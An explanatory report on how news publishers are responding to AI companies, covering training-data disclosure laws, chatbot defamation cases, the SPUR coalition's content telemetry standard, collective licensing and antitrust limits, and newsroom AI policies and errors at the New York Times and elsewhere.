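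Companies use the Commission's template to report their main datasets, the names of their crawlers and the period in which those crawlers collected data. For scraped material, a large company must list the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content it took. That list would probably include most newspapers with a few thousand articles online. C4 held text from about 15 million websites, so a tenth of a similar collection would be 1.5 million.

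But the newspaper would learn only that its domain was on the list, not which articles the company had copied or how many. Those details matter in American courts, which award statutory damages per work. The summary also covers training but not retrieval, so a publisher can't use it to find out how often a chatbot used its reporting. Sulzberger asked for transparency about "when and how" AI companies use news, and the EU rule requires only a small part of that.

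Two American bills would make AI developers disclose more about the copyrighted works they train on. The TRAIN Act, which senators reintroduced in July 2025, would let a copyright owner who believes in good faith that a developer trained on its work get a subpoena for the training records. If the developer didn't comply, a court would presume that it had copied the work. The CLEAR Act, introduced in February 2026, would make developers tell the Copyright Office which copyrighted works are in their training data before they release a model. Neither bill has become law.

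The TRAIN Act would be particularly useful to small publishers. A local paper can't pay for years of fighting over evidence, as the Times has done with OpenAI, but it could probably afford a subpoena.

California has a weaker rule. Since January 2026, developers have had to publish a general description of their training datasets, including whether they contain copyrighted material. A company can satisfy that part by answering yes, which gives publishers no new information. Elon Musk's xAI sued to stop the law, arguing that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets. In Britain, the House of Lords tried repeatedly in 2025 to add a disclosure duty to a data bill, but the government defeated each attempt.

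The trade secret objection has some merit. Developers compete partly on how they choose and mix their data, and a complete list would help rivals copy them. But the objection is weaker when a company would only have to tell one newspaper, in confidence, which of its articles it used. Developers also say they often can't tell who owns the text in a dataset of trillions of words. That is true of text that other people have reposted, but a company that scraped a newspaper's website knows the address of each page it took.

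Nobody has proposed a bill on retrieval as detailed as the TRAIN Act. The bot bill would help somewhat, because it would make bots declare their purpose and publishers could then count their visits. But an AI company may fetch an article once, store it and use it in 50,000 answers. Publishers that want to charge by use need to know how many answers used the article, and so far they can get that number only by contract.

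### Liability for defamation

Last, Sulzberger wants AI companies to be legally responsible for defamatory content they generate. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about the uninspected bridges, and it answers that the county engineer took bribes to skip the inspections. If a newspaper printed that and it was false, the engineer could sue. In the United States, he would have to show that the paper made a false statement of fact to other people, that the statement damaged his reputation, and that the paper was at fault. To prove fault, a private person usually has to show that the publisher was careless, while a public official or celebrity has to show that it knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility.

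Two things make it harder to sue the chatbot's maker. One is Section 230, a 1996 law under which a website isn't treated as the publisher of information that someone else provided, so a newspaper generally can't be sued over a reader's comment. AI companies can argue that their models only rearrange what other people have written. But the law doesn't protect a company that helps create the information, and the chatbot alone wrote the sentence about bribes. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 might not cover AI-generated content, though the court didn't decide that question.

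An AI company would have a better defence under Section 230 if its product quoted a newspaper's false claim word for word. The newspaper would be liable for the original article, but the AI company might not be for repeating it. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a bill in 2023 to remove Section 230 protection from generative AI altogether, but another senator blocked it.

The other difficulty is proving fault, as the first major American case showed. ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzling money from a gun rights group. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without relying on Section 230. The journalist hadn't believed the answer, OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT could make mistakes, and Walters couldn't show that the company was careless or that he had lost anything.

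Other plaintiffs have better facts than Walters did. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 over false statements in AI Overviews that the state's attorney general was suing it. The company says customers cancelled contracts as a result, which would be evidence of damage that Walters didn't have. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta over false claims that he had taken part in the Capitol riot, and Meta settled in August 2025. He then sued Google over other false statements that he says he had complained about repeatedly. Leaving a false answer in place after a complaint will make it harder for a company to deny fault.

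Sulzberger objected that AI companies use disclaimers to avoid responsibility, and quoted Microsoft's warning that Copilot was "for entertainment purposes only". The Walters ruling shows that such warnings can protect companies from liability. In 2026, New York's legislature almost unanimously passed a bill that would have required AI platforms to warn users that AI answers may be inaccurate. Its sponsors, Clyde Vanel and Kristen Gonzalez, introduced it after Meta's AI invented sexual harassment allegations against them and other state lawmakers. But if the bill had become law, AI companies could have cited the compulsory warning in their defense whenever someone sued.

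Hochul vetoed the bill on 20 November, according to *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (Campbell, 2026). She objected that it would also have covered artistic work that nobody expects to be factual, and might have violated free-speech protections. Trade groups representing OpenAI and Meta had lobbied against it on similar grounds. A defamation law would be less open to that objection, because American courts have long allowed people to sue over false and damaging statements of fact.

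Claimants have an easier time in Europe. English law generally doesn't require them to prove fault, although they must show serious harm to their reputation. There is also no equivalent of Section 230 for text that a company's own software generates. In September 2025 a Hamburg court ordered xAI to stop its chatbot Grok from repeating a false claim about the funding of Campact, a German campaign group. But the EU has no common defamation law, and the Commission withdrew a proposed directive that would have made it easier to prove fault in lawsuits over AI.

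Even a strong liability rule wouldn't cover most of the errors Sulzberger described. He complained that Grok described Charlie Kirk, the American activist, as alive after his assassination. That was a serious mistake, but it didn't defame anyone. A strict rule could also hurt publishers, since some now run chatbots on their own websites and would be liable for false statements those chatbots produce. Of his four requests, this one would most help people like the county engineer, though it would do the least for publishers' income.

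### Where the four requests stand in December 2026

| Request | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep copyright strong | No new law; courts are deciding whether training is fair use | Text and data mining allowed unless the owner opts out; Commission preparing a revision | No commercial exception; government dropped its preferred opt-out plan |
| Identify bots and limit scraping | Bills in the House and Senate; New York's legislature passed its own | No general duty to identify bots; opt-outs can have legal force | Private member's bill without government backing; regulator has placed requirements on Google |
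| Disclose use of news | TRAIN and CLEAR Acts not passed; California requires general summaries | Training summaries compulsory; nothing comparable for retrieval | No general duty |
| Liability for defamation | Ordinary law applies; reach of Section 230 unsettled | National laws apply; Hamburg court acted against xAI | Ordinary libel law applies |

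## Can publishers act together?

Sulzberger's fourth step is "Join together". He wants publishers to join amicus briefs, work through their trade associations, team up with other creative industries and study how the music business survived Napster. Publishers have found it fairly easy to share the cost of lawsuits, lobbying and technical work, but they have had much less success bargaining together. When the coalition SPUR published its first technical standard in October 2026, no AI company had committed to using it. Denmark's publishers, who negotiate as one group, still had no deal with OpenAI in May.

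Alliances with other industries work best when everyone wants the same thing from a government. In February 2025 British newspapers ran identical front pages for a campaign called Make It Fair, on the same day that more than 1,000 musicians released a silent album. Both groups were protesting against the government's opt-out plan for AI training. The government stopped backing the plan a year later, though the protests were not the only reason.

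Newspapers and musicians have fewer shared interests when it comes to AI answers. Musicians mostly fear that a model trained on their songs will produce competing ones. Newspapers also lose readers when a chatbot answers questions using that morning's story, and a musicians' union has little reason to spend its lobbying budget on that problem.

Trade associations have had mixed results. In October 2026, seven associations of European and Canadian publishers asked the EU and Canada for a "firm commitment" to support independent media. Their statement named no technology company and proposed no legal text (Rijo, 2026, *Seven publisher groups ask EU, Canada to act on AI search summaries*). A government could therefore agree to it without taking any action.

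One of the seven, the French association APIG, had already achieved more with a complaint to France's competition authority. In July the authority ordered Meta to resume negotiations with publishers in good faith and to hand over data on payments within 15 days. Another, the European Publishers Council, filed one of the complaints that preceded the European Commission's antitrust investigation into Google's use of publishers' content for AI.

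### Is an AI investor America's biggest political donor?

Sulzberger argued that publishers can counter the AI companies' political influence only by working together. As evidence of that influence, he said that a venture capital firm with many AI investments had become the country's biggest political donor. He didn't name the firm or give a figure.

The description fits Andreessen Horowitz. In August 2025 it helped launch Leading the Future, a political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. The firm and other technology donors committed more than $100 million to the group. The claim can only be true of the 2026 campaign, because Elon Musk spent more than $250 million on the 2024 elections, far more than the firm did. Even for 2026, the ranking may depend on the date and on whether the partners' personal donations count.

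The firm's donations are also weak evidence of a campaign against publishers. Leading the Future has mainly fought state regulation of AI, and Andreessen Horowitz has given large sums to a separate group that promotes cryptocurrency. Sulzberger is right that publishers face opponents with far more money, but a publisher that repeats the ranking to a legislator should first find a source for it and say which period it covers.

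### How SPUR grew

The largest new alliance is SPUR (Standards for Publisher Usage Rights). The idea goes back to June 2025, when Jon Slade, chief executive of the Financial Times, suggested a "kind of NATO for news". He complained that publishers were each spending more every year "just trying to hold stuff back", according to Press Gazette's *UK news giants form NATO for news group to defend against AI*.

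The BBC, the Financial Times, The Guardian, the Telegraph and Sky News launched SPUR in February 2026. In an open letter, their chiefs promised to work with technology companies on "responsible, rights-cleared pathways" to journalism. Mediahuis, which owns newspapers in several European countries, joined them as a founding member.

SPUR announced 30 new members at the Marseille congress on 3 June, bringing it by its own count to 36 publishers and affiliated organisations. They included Canada's Globe and Mail, the Swiss group Ringier and, as an affiliate, WAN-IFRA itself. Sulzberger had spoken two days earlier, but his speech probably didn't prompt them to join, since he didn't mention SPUR and 30 organisations are unlikely to have made that decision in two days.

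The Associated Press joined in July as the first American founding member. The Times, Agence France-Presse and The Economist followed on 12 October, in a group of more than 40. The Straits Times' *NYT, Economist among publishers joining coalition to curb unpaid AI use* (2026) put the total at more than 80 members in over 20 countries, while *Controlling the Machines*, by the media analyst Paul Sweeting (2026), counted 76. Tobitt reported that the Times's head of strategic partnerships, Rebecca Grossman-Cohen, said it wanted standards that are "not unilaterally set by tech platforms". The owner of the Daily Mail took a seat on the board in November, according to *Daily Mail joins the coalition of publishers taking on AI news scrapers* (Owen, 2026).

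Members fund all of SPUR's work. Founding members pay the most and sit on the board, while small publishers can become associates for a nominal fee (Tobitt, 2026, *AI licensing coalition SPUR in huge expansion*). The October group included a network of 120 community publishers and Blog Preston, a local site in the north of England (Granger, 2026, *AI doesn't adhere to borders*).

SPUR writes technical standards and has tested whether scrapers can get past its members' defences. It doesn't sell licences or negotiate prices. Its members still make their own deals with AI companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news*).

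### How the first standard works

A publisher's server can record that a bot fetched an article, but not how many answers later drew on a stored copy. SPUR's Content Telemetry Standard gives AI systems a common way to report how they use an article after fetching it.

Suppose a resident asks a chatbot which bridges the county failed to inspect, and the system uses a local newspaper's article. If the chatbot's maker had adopted the standard, its software could report up to five events:

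1. Retrieved: the system gets the article, from the newspaper's site or from a stored copy.
2. Grounded: the system puts text from the article into the material the model uses to write its answer. A system may retrieve 20 articles and ground its answer in only three.
3. Cited: the answer names the newspaper or links to the article.
4. Displayed: the resident sees the link or an excerpt. Version 1.0 of the standard uses the word "presented".
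5. Engaged: the resident does something with it, such as clicking the link or copying the text.

Each report identifies the article, the event and the time (Digiday, *WTF is SPUR’s publisher-run Content Telemetry Framework?*). To meet SPUR's proposed terms, an AI company would have to send these reports in real time to a destination the publisher chooses (Tobitt, 2026, *SPUR publishes ‘common language’ for tracking AI use of publisher content*).

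David Buttle, a consultant who co-founded SPUR and previously worked on the Financial Times's deal with OpenAI, wants publishers to charge AI companies each time they use an article, not each time they scrape it. At 0.6 cents per use, an article that appears in 50,000 answers earns its publisher $300. At 0.6 cents per scrape, the publisher earns 0.6 cents if the AI company scrapes the article once and keeps a copy.

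But publishers can't check most of the reports. The journalist Ulrike Langer pointed out in July that under the draft, publishers could independently confirm only retrieval, because their servers can record it. The AI company reports the other four events itself, and it would also pay the bill. A digital signature can prove which company sent a report, but not that the report is true or that the company reported every event.

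If the company in the example reported 40,000 uses and left out 10,000, the publisher would lose $60 on one article and have no way of knowing. Across 5,000 such articles, it would lose $300,000. Buttle says that publishers should negotiate the right to audit the company's records, and that independent firms will eventually do the checking, as they do in online advertising. Until then, publishers can use the figures to see which articles AI systems use most, but shouldn't rely on them to calculate an exact bill.

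The standard also can't make anyone report. A publisher can require reporting in a licence, and SPUR Coalition's *SPUR Content Telemetry Profile* provides computer-readable terms for this. That helps publishers that have deals or enough bargaining power to get them. A small newspaper whose articles an AI company takes without a licence will learn nothing unless the company volunteers the information.

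### Has any AI company adopted it?

No AI company had committed to SPUR's content tracking standard when SPUR released version 1.0 on 2 October (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *SPUR releases AI content tracking standard, invites tech firms to advisory board*). SPUR had invited OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft to join an advisory board, but none had confirmed. Google said only that it "frequently" engages with SPUR and similar groups.

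The companies that do plan to use it are intermediaries such as TollBit, which benefit if more articles go through paid channels. According to the Independent Media Association's *SPUR expands global publisher coalition as work accelerates on AI standards*, Microsoft attended a feedback session in London, and SPUR has held discussions with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. Taking part in these talks does not commit an AI company to reporting anything.

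AI companies have some good reasons to hesitate. Reports about what people see and click could reveal something about private conversations. SPUR strengthened the privacy protections after its public consultation. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have also started developing their own reports for publishers, which lets them choose what to disclose.

AI companies also have a less admirable reason not to adopt the standard. The Times spent years fighting OpenAI for records of what ChatGPT told its users. A company that adopted the standard for unlicensed articles would be voluntarily sending publishers similar evidence, with each item dated. Its lawyers seem unlikely to agree to that while courts are still deciding whether the use is legal.

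Buttle expects companies that refuse to report to lose access to the most valuable journalism. But publishers can't reliably keep them out, which weakens the threat. SPUR's technical lead, Alex Springer, acknowledged that an AI developer can use free credits from outside scraping services to get articles faster than it can negotiate a licence. Many AI companies won't have a strong reason to adopt the standard until publishers have better blocks or a court ruling makes unlicensed use expensive.

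### Groups that bargain for their members

Some publishers have gone further and asked a central body, known as a collective management organisation, to negotiate for them. These organisations are common in music. They license many owners' work together, collect the money and divide it among the owners. A May 2026 Reuters Institute article described two for news.

The RSL Collective, launched in September 2025, is trying to license publishers' work collectively worldwide. A publisher adds a machine-readable file to its website setting out its terms for AI companies, and can join the collective at the same time. An AI company could then buy one licence covering every member's work, though publishers could withdraw particular articles or stay out of a licence with a particular company. The collective had about 1,500 members by May, including The Guardian, the Associated Press and Reddit, but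 its licence was not yet active.

A single licence would suit small publishers best. If an AI company paid the collective $100 million a year, an equal split among 1,500 members would give each about $67,000, which is a lot for a local site that has never received an offer. News Corp, which reportedly gets about $50 million a year from OpenAI alone, would have no reason to accept anything close to that. The collective could pay members according to use, but it would need the kind of data SPUR's standard is meant to provide.

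Douglas McCabe, The Guardian's strategy chief, told the Marseille congress that collective licensing "will minimise the outcome" and that SPUR wasn't arguing for it. He may well be right about The Guardian, which already has a deal with OpenAI. But the many publishers with no offer from an AI company have less to lose from a shared price.

Denmark is the best test so far of what happens when nearly all publishers act together. In 2021, its publishers set up a collective body, DPCMO, which represents almost the whole Danish news industry, including the public broadcaster. DPCMO reached interim agreements with Google, Bing and three smaller search engines over the excerpts they show in search results, but it and Google still disagreed about the final price.

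DPCMO has had much less success with AI developers. Its chief executive, Karen Rønde, said that OpenAI and Google don't dispute having trained their AI models, including Gemini, on Danish journalism but won't pay for it. DPCMO offered mediation or arbitration to several technology companies, and many declined. In February 2026 it announced a lawsuit against OpenAI. By May no Danish publisher had a deal with the company, while Le Monde, Axel Springer and Spain's Prisa all did.

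Danish publishers gave up the chance of early individual deals and had not yet got a joint one. Their approach hasn't necessarily failed, because OpenAI appears to prefer one large partner per country, so most Danish papers would probably have got nothing anyway, and the lawsuit could still bring payment for all of them. But their experience suggests that acting together isn't enough when an AI company can do without a country's news or take it without paying. Publishers in a larger market than Denmark, which has only about six million people, might do better.

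### What can publishers learn from music?

Sulzberger compared AI companies to Napster, which let people swap songs for free from 1999 to 2001. Doug Leeds, a co-founder of RSL, made the same comparison in comments to the Reuters Institute. People wanted single songs without having to buy the album, and Napster provided them, but it paid nobody for the music and would eventually have ruined the businesses that made it. Apple and Spotify later offered the same convenience and paid for the music.

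The record companies had to win in court first. They sued Napster in December 1999, and an appeals court ruled largely in their favour in February 2001. Napster shut down its service that summer. Apple opened its music store, a cheap legal alternative, about two years later, in 2003. In the meantime, people moved to other pirate services, and American revenue from recorded music fell by about half between 1999 and 2015, before streaming brought growth back. A news publisher with a few months of cash would not survive such a slow recovery.

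Collective licensing in music is much older than Napster and mostly concerns songwriters. In the United States, the organisations ASCAP and BMI sell radio stations, bars and other businesses a licence to play millions of songs. The system depends on a clear legal right to payment for public performances, which the Supreme Court upheld for restaurant music in 1917. It also needs a way to estimate how often each song plays, and songs are fairly easy to identify.

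American courts haven't yet settled whether AI companies need permission to use news articles. It's also harder to measure how much an article contributed to an AI answer than to count how often a radio station played a song. If a model draws on four reports about a county's bridges, publishers have no obvious way to divide the credit.

News is also easier to replace than music. Someone who wants to hear a particular Beatles song won't accept a different band, but several newspapers usually report the same facts. Three companies control most of the world's recorded music, whereas an AI company that can't reach a deal with one newspaper can try thousands of others.

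Sweeting prefers a comparison with DVDs. Film studios controlled the encryption on the discs, so companies that wanted to sell DVD players had to sign the studios' licence and follow its design rules. Hackers soon broke the encryption, but the licence still gave the studios a large legal market. He thinks SPUR is right to try to control the technical standard, but may be too late. The studios and the electronics makers developed the DVD together, whereas AI companies built their products before SPUR existed.

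GEMA, a collective body that represents songwriters in Germany, won its Munich case against OpenAI over memorised song lyrics. Few songwriters could have paid for that lawsuit alone. The ruling is an encouraging precedent for the Danish publishers' case, although it is easier to condemn a model for repeating lyrics word for word than for summarising news.

### What competition law allows

Newspapers compete with one another, so competition law limits what they can agree on. Under American law, rivals generally may not fix prices, even when the buyer is much larger than all of them. If 40 publishers agreed to refuse any offer below 0.6 cents per use, they would risk prosecution. They would be much safer if they agreed on a common format for reporting uses and then each set its own price.

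That distinction helps explain why SPUR stays away from prices. Alessandro De Zanche, a consultant and former News UK executive, told Digiday that SPUR is about who may use publishers' work and on what terms. Digiday also described SPUR's logic as "dozens moving in lockstep" on blocking, among other things. A publisher can decide on its own to block a crawler, but an agreement among publishers to block it until the AI company pays could still count as an illegal boycott.

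A body that sells a joint licence faces more scrutiny. The US government sued ASCAP and BMI on competition grounds, and since 1941 both have operated under court-approved settlements. They must license anyone who asks, a judge can set the fee if the two sides disagree, and songwriters remain free to make their own deals. In 1979 the Supreme Court held that a joint licence like theirs isn't automatically illegal price-fixing, because immediate access to millions of songs is a product that no single songwriter can sell. The RSL Collective could make the same argument for news.

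The law firm Steptoe warned in *Hot issues at the intersection of AI antitrust and intellectual property* that a large pool of content would attract more AI companies and make it harder to protect owners who stay outside. It thought this might revive debate about compulsory licensing, in which the law makes owners license their work. Compulsory licensing would conflict with Sulzberger's second step, because publishers would be paid but could no longer refuse to license their work. If a news collective were very successful, its members might therefore lose some of the control he wants them to keep.

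Congress could give publishers an antitrust exemption. Since 2018, its members have several times proposed a bill that would let news organisations bargain jointly with the largest platforms, but it has never passed. European law expressly permits and regulates collective management organisations, so the Danish publishers have a clearer legal basis for acting together than an American group would.

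### Publishers that do better alone

At the Marseille congress, Louis Dreyfus, chief executive of Le Monde, questioned the value of SPUR. His paper already had deals with OpenAI, Perplexity and Meta, and he expected to sign more in 2026. He said collective action can make a company "less agile, less powerful".

Buttle told Langer that Le Monde's deal was a payment from OpenAI to avoid a legal threat. He argued that OpenAI would use the articles either way, so the contract gives "the illusion of control". He added that The Guardian and the Financial Times have OpenAI deals and belong to SPUR. Le Monde could therefore join and keep its OpenAI money, but their example doesn't show what it would gain. SPUR's standard is open-source, so Dreyfus can let other publishers pay to develop it and then write it into his next contract.

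The temptation to leave is greater in a group that bargains over price. Suppose ten national newspapers, in a country where the law allows it, agree to hold out for $2 million a year each. An AI company then offers one of them $3 million. That newspaper gains by accepting, and the company spends $3 million instead of $20 million and has much less need of the other nine. The Danish publishers have avoided this so far because almost all of them negotiate through one organisation and have stuck with it.

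Members of a broad coalition also want different things. The Associated Press earns most of its money by licensing news to others, so an AI company can be another customer. A newspaper that sells advertising loses money when an AI company answers its readers' questions. The BBC, which British households fund through a licence fee, may care more about credit and accuracy than about price.

Ownership could also make it harder for publishers to act together. In CJR's *To Survive the AI Age, Publishers Are Finally Working Together* (2026), a director of The Guardian's parent company asked whether SPUR should accept The Washington Post, whose owner, Jeff Bezos, founded Amazon. Excluding such publishers would make SPUR more independent of the technology industry, but also smaller.

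Publishers' past alliances give little reason for confidence. De Zanche told Digiday that their joint efforts in online advertising ended up as one sales channel among dozens. He thinks AI may be different because lawyers, editors and chief executives are now in charge instead of advertising staff. Buttle expects a court ruling to make the biggest difference. He told Langer that an American precedent against unlicensed retrieval would probably "force a licensing market into existence".

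A small publisher has less to weigh than Le Monde because it has no deal to protect. Associate membership of SPUR is cheap and could give it better advice on blocking scrapers. If it also joins a licensing collective, it should make sure it can leave and keep its right to sue over past copying.

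## How should newsrooms use AI themselves?

Sulzberger's fifth step, "Use AI the right way", is for newsrooms to set standards and then use the technology aggressively. He warned that a change this large will destroy organisations that refuse to adapt. So far, newsrooms have had the most success using AI to search and sort material that a journalist then checks. They have had more trouble when AI writes text for readers, and several of the worst errors have been invented quotations.

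### What the Times allows

Zach Seward, the Times's first editorial director of AI initiatives, wrote principles before his team tried anything with AI, according to TheWrap's *After a Rocky Year, Newsrooms Push Deeper Into AI*. The paper adopted them in March 2024, and InPublishing's *NYT issues guidance on its A.I. principles* reprinted them. Under the principles, journalists must vet what AI produces and editors must review it. Articles should also tell readers how the paper used AI and what it did to reduce the risk of bias or mistakes.

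Staff may use AI to summarise articles, brainstorm ideas, analyse documents and draft social media posts or news quizzes, according to eWeek's *The Gray Lady On the Cutting Edge*. They may not use it to draft or significantly revise an article or to get around a paywall, and they may not publish AI-generated images without a label. Seward calls the published article a "red line".

Freelancers have stricter rules. They may not use AI even to clean up or rephrase their own writing, according to Arab News' *NYT warns freelancers over AI use following string of accidents* (2026). *Your AI Policy Ends Where the Auto Setting Begins* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that in November 2026 the photo department told contributors to avoid Photoshop 2027 on Times assignments, because some of its functions may use generative AI without making that clear. Rules like these are hard to follow when ordinary software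 has AI built in.

Seward's team of eight builds tools for the newsroom. Nguyen (2025), in *Inside The New York Times's A.I. toolkit*, describes one called Cheatsheet, which looks like a spreadsheet. A reporter uploads material such as police records, picks a task like translation or quote extraction, and gets a new column of results. Another tool, the Manosphere Report, transcribes and summarises dozens of podcasts and emails the results to journalists. It gave the paper an early sign that conservative media were turning against the Trump administration over the Epstein files, according to *How The New York Times uses a custom AI tool*.

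More than 100 Times journalists asked another tool, the Epstein Files Engine, about 4,500 questions between February and mid-June 2026, according to Abu-Fadel (2026) in *New York Times folds newsroom AI agents into one tool*. These figures don't measure how often its answers were right.

### From 500 hours of recordings to a story

In 2024, a Times reporter needed to get through 500 hours of leaked Zoom recordings from an election interference group before Election Day. Listening to them all would have taken one person more than 12 working weeks. Digiday's *Inside The New York Times' AI newsroom strategy* describes what Seward's team did.

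Software first transcribed the recordings, producing 5 million words. A keyword search wasn't much help, because the group's members didn't announce that they planned to spread misinformation. The team instead used semantic search, which matches passages by meaning, so a search for "discouraging people from voting" can find a conversation that contains none of those words. The software picked out passages for the reporter, and the work led to a major story before the election.

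When the software finds a passage, a reporter can easily check it by playing that part of the recording. Cheatsheet, which grew out of this project, labels its AI-generated columns to remind users to verify them. Seward tells staff to be as suspicious of a model's output as they would be of a source they had just met.

The software's omissions are much harder to notice, because nobody looks at the passages it leaves out. A newsroom can estimate how much the software misses by having someone read a few randomly chosen hours of transcript in full.

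The Times used a similar method on a disorganised list of 10,000 people who had registered for a tax cut in Puerto Rico. A program searched the web for every name, and AI checked the results for signs that interested the reporter. Some of the output was wrong, but it gave the reporter a better list of people to call, and a bad lead wasted only a phone call.

### What other newsrooms have gained

Cleveland's Plain Dealer has gone further than the Times would allow, with an AI "rewrite desk" that turns reporters' material into drafts. A veteran of the newsroom told CJR that its reporters produce as many stories per week as before but have an extra day for reporting in the field. The veteran supports the project, though, and the claim doesn't account for how much extra work editors have taken on.

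Business Insider began piloting AI-written stories in late 2025. Editors oversee the stories, which run under the byline "Business Insider AI News Desk" and include politics briefs and reports on Powerball jackpots. Business Insider's editor-in-chief, Jamie Heller, told TheWrap that extra reporting wouldn't necessarily add much to such stories. They are cheap to produce, but a chatbot can also easily replace them.

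There is less evidence that AI has strengthened publishers' businesses. *Where publishers are seeing AI's real value* (Roper, 2025), a report for WAN-IFRA, found that publishers were still struggling to measure the return on their AI spending.

Small newsrooms can at least keep the cost down. Seward told Langer that they could accomplish a lot with one dedicated person, even someone who also has other jobs. He limits experiments at the Times by giving a colleague a fixed time, such as two days, to explore an idea.

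### Can a person check everything?

Jessica Davis, vice president of AI product at USA Today Co., spent nine months researching how newsrooms can evaluate AI. She told the Marseille congress that having a person review every output doesn't scale, because the reviewer becomes a bottleneck and eventually burns out, according to GXpress' *USA Today's Davis* (2026). She recommends evaluations, in which a newsroom defines a good result precisely enough to measure and tests the system against that definition.

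Her example was an AI agent that helps journalists request public records. The law differs in each of the 50 states, and officials can reject a request that cites the wrong statute. Her team spent months on the agent, but it kept getting details slightly wrong. Asking journalists to rate its work with a thumbs up or down didn't help, and they were too busy for long feedback forms. The team then worked with a group of journalists to define what a successful request needed, turned those requirements into a test, and released the agent within a week.

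Such a test could use 200 sample requests for which a lawyer has already identified the right statute. If the agent gets 30 wrong before a change and 4 wrong after it, the developers know the change helped. Reading a few outputs wouldn't reliably show them that.

The head of AI at Newsquest, the company's British subsidiary, says in Microsoft's *USA TODAY brings AI into real newsroom workflows* (2026) that the agent has enabled requests that led to five or six front-page stories. Microsoft was promoting its own technology, and it is unclear how many requests those stories took. Davis's one-week figure may also make evaluations look better than they are, since her team had already spent months learning how the agent failed.

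The Times has a similar system called Stet. Editors wrote a list of qualities a good summary should have. Software scores every AI-generated summary against that list, and editors review a random sample.

Sampling is good at measuring how often a system fails but poor at catching rare errors. Suppose AI writes 1,000 summaries and ten contain a serious mistake. An editor who spends a minute on each needs almost 17 hours to read them all. Reading a random 50 takes less than an hour but has about a 60% chance of missing all ten bad summaries. Automatic scoring may catch some of the mistakes the editor misses, if it can recognise that kind of mistake.

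Davis's conclusion therefore makes sense for story tags or internal research, where an occasional error does little damage. A journalist should still check every AI-generated quotation or accusation before publication. If there are too many to check, the newsroom should publish fewer.

### Errors that people missed

On 14 April 2026 the Times attributed remarks to Pierre Poilievre, Canada's Conservative leader, that he had never made. An AI tool had summarised his views and presented the summary as a quotation. The Times corrected the article on 1 May, according to Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*. The editors' note, reproduced by Willison (2026), said the reporter should have checked what the tool returned.

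The reporter was the paper's Canada bureau chief, so stricter rules for freelancers wouldn't have prevented the mistake. The case also shows a weakness in the Times's distinction between research and writing, because words from a research tool can end up in an article.

The Times had already dropped a freelance critic who used AI to help write a book review. A reader noticed that the review contained material similar to a review in The Guardian, according to TheWrap's *New York Times Cuts Ties With Book Review Writer Over AI Use*. The technology site Ars Technica retracted an article with AI-generated quotations and fired a reporter, according to OECD's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI-Generated Fabricated Quotes Published* (2026).

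Human review doesn't always catch mistakes. The newspaper chain McClatchy uses a tool built on Claude to rewrite its reporters' stories for different audiences. At its Sacramento Bee, the tool's version of a story about sexual assault allegations against a congressman mixed up different accusers' experiences, according to CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026). The original reporters had reviewed that version and missed the mistake. McClatchy said an editor had changed the article because it was unclear which witness had made a statement.

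Software can help catch invented quotations by searching the source material for the exact words of each quotation and flagging any it can't find. It would help less with the Sacramento error, which a reporter could find only by comparing the new version with the original reporting. That comparison takes up some of the time the AI tool is supposed to save.

### What the Times's journalists want

The Times Guild represents more than 1,500 editorial, advertising and support staff. Its contract expired on 28 February 2026, according to Fox News' *New York Times staffers rally outside headquarters demanding fair contract, AI protections*. The union wants the Times to disclose its use of AI to readers, to let journalists remove their bylines if editors used AI on a piece without their knowledge, and to share its income from AI licensing.

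The union also wants human oversight of any use of AI. On 27 April, management struck out or altered most of the union's AI proposals, including this one, according to CJR's *Fighting the Machine* (2026). The newspaper's own principles already require human guidance and review, but managers argue that AI changes too quickly to put such rules in a contract. They did offer not to create digital replicas of journalists without their consent.

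Managers have a point about detailed rules. If "oversight" meant reading every output, the clause might forbid the sampling that Stet relies on. But a contract could require an editor to approve everything the Times publishes, and that rule would still make sense however good the models become. The union could enforce it even if the company rewrote its own principles, which it can do at any time.

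The union has reason to worry about changes. In March, Isaac Aronow, a member of its bargaining committee, said in The NewsGuild's *Inside AI negotiations at The New York Times* that management was promising not to put AI-generated text on the website. By August, the Times was showing AI summaries to a small group of people who used its site search, according to Tani's *New York Times tests out AI-generated search summaries* (2026). The summaries draw only on Times journalism and aren't articles, so they don't cross Seward's red line, but readers still see AI-generated text.

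The demand for licensing money resembles Sulzberger's own argument that AI companies should pay the people whose work they use. Aronow said he gets a share when the Times licenses one of his articles in Brazil, but nothing when it licenses the whole archive for AI training. Marc Lacey, a managing editor, replied that Times journalists are among the best paid in the industry and that licensing income supports the newsroom. That is a better answer than an AI company could give, because the Times paid to produce the work. The sum is also modest, since a tenth of Amazon's reported $20 million to $25 million a year, divided among 1,500 people, would give each about $1,300 to $1,700.

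*New York Times Staffers Protest 175th Anniversary Gala* (Katz, 2026) reports that the talks were still unresolved on 17 September, when members protested outside the paper's 175th anniversary gala. The Times has accused the union of slowing the talks, according to Fox News' *New York Times Guild rallies for AI protections and fair contract terms*. In a separate dispute, the union for the paper's technology staff accuses managers of using AI to monitor the staff's work.

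Unions elsewhere have won some protections. The Seattle Times agreed that AI won't interview sources or write stories, but its union says copy editors and photographers remain unprotected (Kaste, 2026, *Seattle Times journalists picket over AI, calling for job protections*). Staff at The Philadelphia Inquirer approved a three-year contract with AI guardrails (Editor and Publisher, *Philadelphia Inquirer employees approve new contract with AI guardrails*). Reuters journalists authorised a strike in November over AI and pay, which would be their first open-ended stoppage since 1980 (Culpepper, 2026, *Reuters journalists authorize strike amid concerns over AI protections and wages*).

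### Buying tools from companies accused of theft

Nieman Lab pointed out in February 2025 that the Times was suing OpenAI and Microsoft while its approved AI tools included models from both. According to *New York Times adopts generative AI tools for journalists* (2025), the approved tools included GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant from a Microsoft subsidiary, and OpenAI's service for developers, which staff could use only with the legal department's approval. Seward later said the newsroom used "pretty much all the commercial AI providers".

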